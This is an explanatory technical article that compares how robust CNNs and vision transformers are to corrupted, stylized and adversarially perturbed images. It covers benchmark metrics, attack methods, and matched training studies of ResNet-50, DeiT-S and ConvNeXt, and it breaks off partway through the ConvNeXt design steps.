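# Modern convolutional design choices and the robustness gap to vision transformers

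## What is the robustness gap between CNNs and vision transformers, and how is it measured?

The robustness gap is the difference in how well convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) classify images that differ from the photographs they were trained on. CNNs, which dominated the field through the 2010s, slide small learned filters over an image. ViTs, which appeared in 2020, cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another through self-attention. The two soon reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. From about 2021, however, researchers reported that ViTs kept more of that accuracy when the test images were blurred, repainted in another style or drawn by hand.

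Several CNN designs might close the gap, and some of them predate the vision transformer. ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned to resemble a transformer. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks rescale a network's channels using a summary of the whole image, and large-kernel networks use much bigger filters. MLP-Mixer, which is related to both CNNs and transformers, uses neither attention nor ordinary convolution.

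"Robustness" can refer to a model's performance under distribution shift or under adversarial attack. Under distribution shift, test images differ from training images in ways that aren't designed to fool the model, such as fog, a cartoon style, or an odd camera angle. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a small change to an image to make a particular model get it wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes corruption robustness as average-case accuracy over a range of corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy under small changes tailored to it.

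### How the two kinds of network work

CNNs and vision transformers both receive an image as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Layer by layer, they turn it into a feature map, a coarser grid with more numbers at each position. A channel consists of the numbers in the same slot at every position. The network then averages over positions, computes one score, or logit, per category, and predicts the category with the highest score.

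A convolution layer moves a small window, the kernel, across the feature map. At each position it multiplies the values under the kernel by learned weights and sums them. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner also responds to it elsewhere. An ordinary convolution combines all channels, while a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, which takes far less computation and makes large kernels practical. A 1×1 convolution complements it by mixing the channels at each position.

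ResNet-50, a CNN from 2015 that is still the usual point of comparison, stacks bottleneck blocks. Each block contains a 1×1 convolution that cuts the number of channels to a quarter, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that restores the original number. A normalization layer and an activation layer follow each convolution. The block also adds its own input to the result, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. An inverted bottleneck instead has more channels in the middle than at the ends.

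Normalization rescales a network's intermediate values to keep them in a steady range during training. ResNets use batch normalization, which computes the mean and variance of each channel over a whole batch of training images. Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which needs only the values from one image. An activation layer applies a simple non-linear function to every value. Without it, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. ResNets use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its curve has a kink at zero. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies each number x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, which gives a similar but smooth curve.

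A ViT works on tokens, one list of numbers for each image patch. A 224×224 image split into patches of 16×16 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and replaces the token with the weighted average of all values. A single attention layer can therefore carry information between any two patches. A 3×3 convolution reaches only adjacent positions, so a CNN has to stack many of them to cover the image. The second half of a ViT block is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. A ViT block has two normalization layers and one activation layer, while a ResNet block has three of each.

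The stem shrinks the image before the first block. A ResNet stem applies a 7×7 convolution and then max pooling, each with a stride of 2, which reduces the grid from 224 to 56 positions per side. The rest of the network reduces it further, to 7. A ViT's patchify stem goes from 224 to 14 in one step by linearly projecting each non-overlapping 16×16 patch. A ViT can instead use a convolutional stem, in which four 3×3 convolutions reach 14 gradually, each halving the grid's side length.

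DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe that works on ImageNet alone, without the much larger datasets used to train the first vision transformers. Its small version, DeiT-S, needs about as much computation as ResNet-50. Swin, another variant, limits attention to local windows and reduces the resolution of its feature grid in stages, as a CNN does.

### Test sets for shifted images

ImageNet-C is the most widely used of the shifted test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, among them sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog, changes of contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Networks under test may not train on these corruptions. Because some corruptions are much harder than others, the score compares a network with AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s,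 the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

An example with invented numbers and only two corruptions shows the effect of dividing by AlexNet's errors. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 28, 32, 38, 46 and 56%, which sum to 200, and AlexNet's sum to 400. The corruption error for fog is then 50. If the network's error rates for brightness sum to 150 and AlexNet's to 250, the corruption error for brightness is 60, and the mCE is the average of the two, 55. The network makes more mistakes in fog than under changed brightness (40% against 30% on average), but its corruption error is lower for fog because AlexNet's average error rate is much higher there (80%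 against 50%).

The measure also rewards a network for having low error on clean images. In the same example, suppose the network's clean error is 23% and AlexNet's is 43%. Changed brightness raises both error rates by exactly seven points on average, so the network's better score of 60 comes entirely from its lower clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. On brightness, the example network would score 100, the same as AlexNet. They found that the relative robustness of real networks had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, although the plain mCE had dropped to 76.7 for ResNet-50.

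Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the object's outline but destroys its texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet put the right label among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of the stylized images, against 92.9% of the normal ones. They also showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

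The remaining test sets contain pictures that people found rather than altered. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 ImageNet categories, such as paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and origami, mostly from Flickr. ImageNet's own annotators had been told to select only photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of the ordinary photographs in the same 200 categories. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, gathered them through image searches for "sketch of" and the category name. When they found fewer than 50 usable drawings for a category, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set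 has somewhat fewer than 50,000 independent pictures.

ImageNet-A requires more caution than the other benchmarks when comparing CNNs with transformers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded natural photographs in 200 categories, deleted every one that a pair of ResNet-50s classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images from the rest. They estimated that people classify about 90% of them correctly. The images are hard for many networks, but they are hard for ResNet-50 by definition, so any architecture that makes different errors has an advantage.

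### Separating robustness from accuracy

A better classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a raw score on ImageNet-R reflects both general accuracy and robustness to the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two test sets, compared with five for the first.

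Their remedy is effective robustness. They plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models with accuracy on the standard set along one axis and accuracy on a shifted set along the other, stretched both axes to a logit scale, and fitted a straight line. The line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

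ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the standard test set typically reach 68% on the shifted one. If a new model also scores 80% on the standard set but reaches 71% on the shifted one, its ρ is three points. On ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of photographs made to resemble the original test set, the line fitted almost perfectly. Among the more accurate models, the largest deviation above the line that Taori and colleagues single out was 2.1 points, for a network trained on far more categories than usual. Differences between architectures mostly vanished once they controlled for accuracy. Their 78 models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, but the study predates vision transformers, so it could not settle whether transformers lie above the line.

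A method can raise ρ while damaging the model, so Taori and colleagues pair ρ with relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the starting model. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models hardened against attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the hardened ResNet-50s had an average τ of −8.5 points. Hardened models lost less accuracy under the shift than expected, but from a much lower starting accuracy.

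Researchers also disagree about whether success on artificial shifts such as ImageNet-C carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found the link weak at best across 204 models. But *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that training with two forms of artificial image distortion cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change on ordinary photographs. The same study found no method that helped on every kind of shift, however. The distortions that helped on ImageNet-R did little for shop fronts photographed in a different country. A design that helps on one test set may therefore do nothing on another, and a single robustness score would hide this difference.

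### Attacks and threat models

An attacker starts with an image x that the network classifies correctly and looks for an altered image z that it misclassifies. The threat model fixes which alterations count. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of valid images within a distance ε of x, and the choice of distance matters a good deal. Three are common:

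- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value.
- The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) limits adversarial changes to 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, 2 in l2 and 75 in l1, with colour values between 0 and 1. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values. An l-infinity attacker can change all of them, each by an amount too small to notice. An l1 attacker who changed them all equally could shift each by only about an eighth of 1/255, and does better to concentrate the changes, for instance by moving 75 values across their entire range. A model can withstand one kind of change and fail under another, so Singh and colleagues distinguish the threat model used in training from "unseen" ones.

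The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, changes with each colour value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A weak attack misses some of the model's errors and so overstates its robust accuracy.

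Croce and Hein traced two common failures of PGD to its constant step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network assigns the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the search stops. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. In one published defence, the gradient vanished for almost every colour value until they divided the logits by a constant, after which the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

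Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling the logits does not change, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 modified images. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for 13 of them. AutoAttack still gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may yet appear.

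Networks with ordinary training have next to no robust accuracy at these limits. The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a problem with two opposing goals:

minimize over θ: the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the set of permitted perturbations δ, and L for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximization for each batch, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Mądry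 and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

Vision transformers have not been shown to be consistently more robust than CNNs to adversarial attacks. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found ViTs and ResNets about equally robust when their size and training matched. They also cite comparisons of models without adversarial training, in which the ranking changed with the threat model.

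### The gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) provide a clean comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on shifted images. They trained both networks with DeiT's recipe, which uses 300 epochs (passes through the training set), the AdamW optimizer, a gradually falling learning rate and six kinds of augmentation and regularization, including blending two training images into one and erasing random rectangles. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion arithmetic operations per image and DeiT-S needs 4.6 billion. The table also includes a variant with depthwise convolutions and more channels, which needs 4.8 billion.

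| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet with depthwise convolutions | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean (accuracy, %) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 9.9 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 51.2 | 50.1 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet-R (accuracy, %) | 39.2 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy, %) | 27.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 |

DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 on every row, but by very different margins. Its mCE is 8.4 points lower, and it correctly classifies more than 1.5 times as many stylized images, though it still misclassifies about five in six. On sketches it leads by 1.4 points, the same as on clean photographs. All of these differences exceed the variation Wang and colleagues saw when they retrained their own modified CNNs from different random starting points, which was at most 0.6 points on any shifted set.

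The depthwise variant allows a rough check on effective robustness because its clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of DeiT-S's. It matches DeiT-S on sketches and comes within 0.6 points on renditions, but most of the gap remains on corrupted and stylized images. One CNN is a poor substitute for a line fitted to dozens, but on these figures much of DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch probably comes from its higher clean accuracy, while its lead on corrupted and stylized images still needs explaining.

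ImageNet-A shows the widest accuracy gap, with 7.0% for ResNet-50 and 19.9% for DeiT-S, but it is the least reliable guide to the size of the robustness gap. One reason is the filter's bias. Taori and colleagues also found that accuracy on this set stays near chance for models weaker than ResNet-50 and climbs steeply for better ones, so a small lead in clean accuracy becomes a large lead on ImageNet-A. The gap also depends on image size. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 320 pixels a side, the scores rose to 15.5% and 23.6%, and the gap shrank from 12.9 points to 8.1. They suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual.

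ResNet-50's mCE of 51.2 in the table is a large improvement on the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured in 2019. The architecture was the same, so most of the 25.5-point drop presumably comes from the newer training recipe. The drop is three times the remaining gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

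## Did the gap come from the architecture or from the training?

The earliest comparisons between CNNs and vision transformers could not separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because the networks differed in both. One network was often several times larger than the other. Some had been pre-trained on many millions of extra images before being fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. The networks usually also differed in their optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and in their augmentations, the random changes applied to training images.

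### The first comparisons

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with ResNets after pre-training on ImageNet (1.3 million images), the larger ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (300 million). With ImageNet alone, the ViTs did worse than ResNets of comparable size on corrupted images and on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but with JFT-300M they did better on both. Accuracy on ordinary photographs generally predicted accuracy on shifted ones, so part of the ViTs' lead probably came from being better classifiers overall.

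The result for training on ImageNet alone seems to conflict with DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50, since both of those networks were also trained only on ImageNet. Different training recipes probably explain the discrepancy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used weights from the ViT's inventors, whereas DeiT's recipe adds the heavy augmentation that a ViT needs when data is scarce.

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViTs with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are scaled-up ResNets, after pre-training both on ImageNet-21k. A ViT with 305 million parameters had an mCE of 45.5, against 58.3 for a BiT with 388 million, although their clean accuracy was within half a point. Neither model size nor pre-training data can explain that gap. But the ViT was trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, while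 the BiT was trained with a different optimizer and no dropout.

Among models trained only on ImageNet, Paul and Chen found a much smaller difference on ImageNet-R, where a small ViT scored 26.1% and ResNet-50 scored 25.3%. Pre-training a larger ViT on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet raised its score from 28.2% to 41.8%, so the pre-training data mattered far more on this test set than the choice between these two architectures.

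*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reported a much bigger lead under adversarial attack. It tested published models with AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step between two colour values in an ordinary image file. A small ViT kept 48.1% accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant 13.2%, though every model fell to almost zero at a limit of 0.01. The ViT had about twice as many parameters and had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Pre-training probably does not explain its lead, since two CNNs pre-trained on even more images scored only 6.5% and 8.1%. Self-attention alone does not explain it either, since Swin-S uses self-attention in every block and scored 7.9%, below the ResNet variant.

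Shao and colleagues traced the ViTs' advantage to fine detail. They computed PGD perturbations with a limit of 0.01 and kept only the rapidly varying part (high frequencies) or only the slowly varying part (low frequencies). The high-frequency part alone cut the ResNet variant to 3.3% accuracy and a ViT to 33.4%, while the low-frequency part left them at 59.0% and 55.8%. They attribute this to CNNs learning more edges and fine patterns, which correlate with the labels but are easy for an attacker to alter. Because the models also had different training recipes, the experiment doesn't show whether convolution caused the CNNs' weakness to high-frequency perturbations.

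Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, questioned the view that transformers are inherently more robust, and pointed to the way CNNs are pre-trained and fine-tuned.

### Matched networks under attack

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to control for model size and training. They objected that earlier work had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a ViT with 86 million. This was somewhat unfair to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose ResNets ranged from 23 million to 965 million parameters, but the ResNets and ViTs had been trained differently. Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. At first each network used a recipe typical of its family. ResNet-50 used stochastic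 gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that dropped tenfold every 30 epochs, and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, a variant of Adam that adapts the step size for each weight, and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. It also used RandAugment, which applies random distortions; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

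With perturbations limited to 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. That 4.3-point lead is far smaller than the 35-point gap between Shao and colleagues' small ViT and their ResNet variant. At the usual limit of 4/255, both networks' accuracy fell to zero, so Bai and colleagues turned to adversarial training.

Training DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe was impractical. DeiT-S's strong augmentations, combined with the adversarial attacks, made the training images too hard, and the network reached about 4% robust accuracy against a five-step PGD attack. Gradually strengthening the augmentations over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations. DeiT-S did train with ResNet-50's recipe, but its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%. Its robust accuracy against a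 100-step PGD attack fell to 31.9%, about the same as ResNet-50's 32.3%.

Bai and colleagues then left ResNet-50's recipe alone and replaced its ReLU activations with the GELU that DeiT-S uses:

| Network after adversarial training | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

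"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" reports that replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 closed a nine-point gap in adversarial robustness with DeiT-S. This is better evidence for a difference in architecture than in training, because an activation function is part of the network, and the transformers' optimizer and augmentations made ResNet-50 worse. It also suggests that matching DeiT-S did not require self-attention. The paper instead concludes that CNNs match transformers under attack once they adopt the transformers' training recipe, and it explains the improvement by citing earlier work on how the kink in ReLU weakens adversarial training. The result covers one pair of networks, one threat model, and a form of adversarial training that saves computation by approximating the attack with a single step.

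Training does account for the gap under another type of attack. The Texture Patch Attack pastes small textured patches onto an image instead of changing every pixel slightly. With four patches covering at most 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, both without adversarial training. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's recipe raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment too raised it to 52.4%. CutMix trains a network on images that contain a rectangle from another image, so the training closely resembles the attack.

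### Matched networks on shifted images

For the comparison on shifted images, Bai and colleagues aligned the training recipes in two ways. They first trained ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's full recipe. Because that might favour DeiT-S, they then changed one ingredient at a time and kept what helped ResNet-50. The cosine schedule helped slightly. AdamW lowered clean accuracy by a point and worsened all three shifted scores, so they went back to SGD. RandAugment with MixUp was the best combination of augmentations for shifted images.

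| Network (100 epochs) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best training recipe for ResNet-50 closed more than half of its gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-C (5.6 of 9.9 points) and Stylized-ImageNet (2.5 of 4.7), and about a third on ImageNet-A. DeiT-S still stayed ahead of every ResNet-50 on every shifted set, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe is not the key to the gap, but their figures support a more mixed conclusion. Choosing the recipe by its scores on the shifted sets somewhat inflates ResNet-50's results, though that recipe also lowered its clean accuracy by more than a point.

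The ImageNet-C scores that Bai and colleagues call mCE are probably not true mCE values. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 scores 57.9 in their results but 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original benchmark. Bai and colleagues most likely averaged the error rates without dividing by AlexNet's. Wang and colleagues followed the same setup and report the same 42.8 for DeiT-S after 300 epochs, so their 51.2 for ResNet-50 is not comparable with 76.7 either. Most of the 25.5-point difference between those two ResNet-50 scores therefore comes from the scoring, not the newer training recipe.

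Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch experiments give a fairer estimate of what training contributes. With DeiT's full recipe, ResNet-50 improved from 57.9 to 50.3 on ImageNet-C, from 3.2% to 8.8% on ImageNet-A, and from 8.3% to 9.5% on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S also improved with the longer recipe, reaching 42.8 on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's 7.6-point improvement on ImageNet-C was about as large as the 7.5-point gap that remained between it and DeiT-S.

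After 300 epochs, DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, so Bai and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, which needs twice as many parameters as DeiT-S to reach a similar clean accuracy (80.2% against 79.9%). The lead of DeiT-S shrank from 10.4 points to 1.6 on ImageNet-A, from 7.5 to 3.0 on ImageNet-C, and from 5.6 to 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. In a larger pair, DeiT-B led ResNet-200 by 4.1, 2.8 and 4.3 points on the same three datasets. So a gap remains between networks of similar clean accuracy, but it is smaller than the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, especially on ImageNet-A.

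### What a better recipe does for an old ResNet

A stronger recipe can also change which network has the better clean accuracy. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the ResNet-50 architecture unchanged and searched for the best way to train it. The usual reference version reaches 76.1% clean accuracy. Their recipes reached 80.4% in 600 epochs, 79.8% in 300, and 78.1% in 100 epochs of training on smaller images. All three used RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and the LAMB optimizer, which suits large batches. The recipes also replaced the usual loss, which trains the network to split its confidence between dog and car when MixUp blends the two, with one that treats both as fully present.

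In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe reached 78.4% accuracy on clean images, and DeiT-S reached 79.8%. ResNet-50 also reaches 79.8% with a recipe of the same length that Wightman and colleagues tuned for it, so the 1.4-point gap came from training a CNN with a transformer's recipe.

Wightman and colleagues then tuned a 300-epoch recipe for DeiT-S with the same care and trained both networks both ways.

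| Recipe | Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 67.9 |
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 79.6 | 68.1 |
| Tuned for DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 67.9 |
| Tuned for DeiT-S | DeiT-S | 80.4 | 69.2 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 is more accurate than DeiT-S when both are trained with ResNet-50's recipe, and DeiT-S is more accurate when both are trained with its own. On ImageNetV2, DeiT-S leads by 0.2 points under ResNet-50's recipe, but that lead could easily be chance. Across 100 ResNet-50 training runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points on ImageNetV2 and 0.1 on ImageNet.

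These results bear on a disagreement over whether to compare architectures using the same training recipe. Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of the architecture A, the training procedure T and measurement noise N. The T that maximizes f for one architecture need not maximize it for another, so giving two networks the same T can still favour one of them. Shao and colleagues made the same argument for using models that their designers had tuned separately, and contrasted this with the single recipe of Bai and colleagues. But with separate tuning, one network may have had more effort spent on it, and nobody can tell from the scores how much. Bai and colleagues partly avoided the problem on shifted images by testing ResNet-50 with both DeiT-S's recipe and one chosen for ResNet-50.

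Wightman and colleagues' search for better training recipes does not show that training alone closes the gap on shifted images. They tested on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2, which has no corruptions or changes of style. ResNet-50 scored the same on ImageNetV2 with both 300-epoch recipes, although its accuracy on the original test set differed by 0.7 points between the two.

### Was self-attention the cause?

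Bai and colleagues attributed the remaining gap on shifted images to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures". One of their arguments used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a trained teacher assigns to each category. If DeiT-S's robustness came from what it had learned, a ResNet-50 student might acquire it. Instead, robustness followed the student's architecture, whichever network was the teacher. The ResNet-50 student reached 76.7% clean accuracy, almost the same as its DeiT-S teacher, but its accuracy was only 5.2% on ImageNet-A and 9.8% on Stylized-ImageNet, and its corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, was 54.2. These results were much closer to an ordinary ResNet-50's than to DeiT-S's. With the roles reversed, a DeiT-S student scored 10.9% on ImageNet-A and 11.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, with an ImageNet-C error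 of 49.3, far ahead of its ResNet-50 teacher.

The distillation test, which Wang and colleagues later repeated, has two weaknesses. The student learns to copy its teacher's answers on training images, but two networks that agree on those images can still respond differently to foggy photos or paintings. Bai and colleagues also distilled with DeiT's recipe, which they had already found to be a poor fit for ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with the best recipe and no teacher beat the distilled one on all three shifted sets. Even without these weaknesses, the test could show only that something about the architecture matters, not which part.

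Bai and colleagues' other argument came from a hybrid network with 21 million parameters that fed features from a small ResNet into a small DeiT. With DeiT's recipe, the hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but it did not reach DeiT-S. They took this as evidence that self-attention is essential, but the gains are modest. Adding them to the scores of the ResNet-50 that used DeiT's recipe gives the hybrid about 5.6% and 10.7%. The ResNet-50 with the best recipe scored 6.3% and 10.8% without any attention.

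Paul and Chen also credited attention, partly because a ViT lost less accuracy than a BiT when they masked random squares of the image. With half of the image masked, the ViT's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and the BiT's from 79% to 52%. But the two models differed in optimizer and regularization as well as in their layers.

A block-level comparison cannot settle the question, because self-attention is only one of the differences between a transformer block and a ResNet block. The activation and normalization layers also differ in kind and number, and the transformer processes each token with a small inverted-bottleneck network. Outside the blocks, DeiT-S also has a patchify stem and keeps the same resolution throughout. Bai and colleagues' hybrid adopted all the changes inside the block at once but kept a convolutional beginning, so any of those changes could explain its gain over ResNet-50,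 and the missing patchify stem could explain its shortfall against DeiT-S. Under adversarial training, they found that changing only the activation function was enough to close the gap.

Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie worked on both the 2021 comparison and the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, which places itself "on the opposite side". By changing components one at a time, Wang and colleagues built CNNs without attention that match or beat DeiT-S. The 2021 measurements remain useful for the networks of that time, but the later result refutes the claim that self-attention is essential.

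## How does ConvNeXt differ from a ResNet, and does it match transformers on shifted images?

ConvNeXt is a CNN that copies the layout of a Swin transformer but contains no attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built it by changing a ResNet-50 one step at a time and recording the accuracy after each step. They wanted to find out how much of the transformers' lead came from self-attention and how much from design choices introduced alongside it. They used clean accuracy to guide the changes and tested robustness only on the finished networks.

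### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Liu and colleagues first replaced ResNet-50's training recipe with one close to DeiT's, which lasts 300 epochs instead of 90. The new recipe includes stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right label. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and they kept it fixed for every later step. Each later figure is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points.

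| Change (each row keeps the changes above it) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1 | 4.1 |
| Modern recipe | 78.8 | 4.1 |
| Blocks per stage changed from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 3, 3, 9, 3 | 79.4 | 4.5 |
| 4×4 patchify stem | 79.5 | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.3 | 2.4 |
| First-stage width raised from 64 to 96 channels | 80.5 | 5.3 |
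| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 | 4.6 |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 | 4.1 |
| 7×7 kernel | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| One activation per block | 81.3 | 4.2 |
| One normalization per block | 81.4 | 4.2 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5 | 4.5 |
| Separate downsampling layers (ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 | 4.5 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 | 4.5 |

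ResNet-50 and Swin-T both have four stages, each with a smaller grid of positions than the last. Swin-T does most of its computation in the third stage, so Liu and colleagues moved more of the ResNet's blocks there. They then replaced the ResNet stem with a convolution that cuts the image into 4×4-pixel patches. The new stem shrinks the image by the same factor as the old one, and it changed accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

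When depthwise convolutions replace the 3×3 convolutions, only the 1×1 layers mix channels. A transformer block divides the work similarly, with attention mixing positions and a small two-layer network mixing channels. Switching to depthwise convolutions nearly halved the computation and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Widening the network more than recovered the loss but raised the computation to 5.3 billion operations, more than the original ResNet-50 needs, so part of this gain came from a bigger network.

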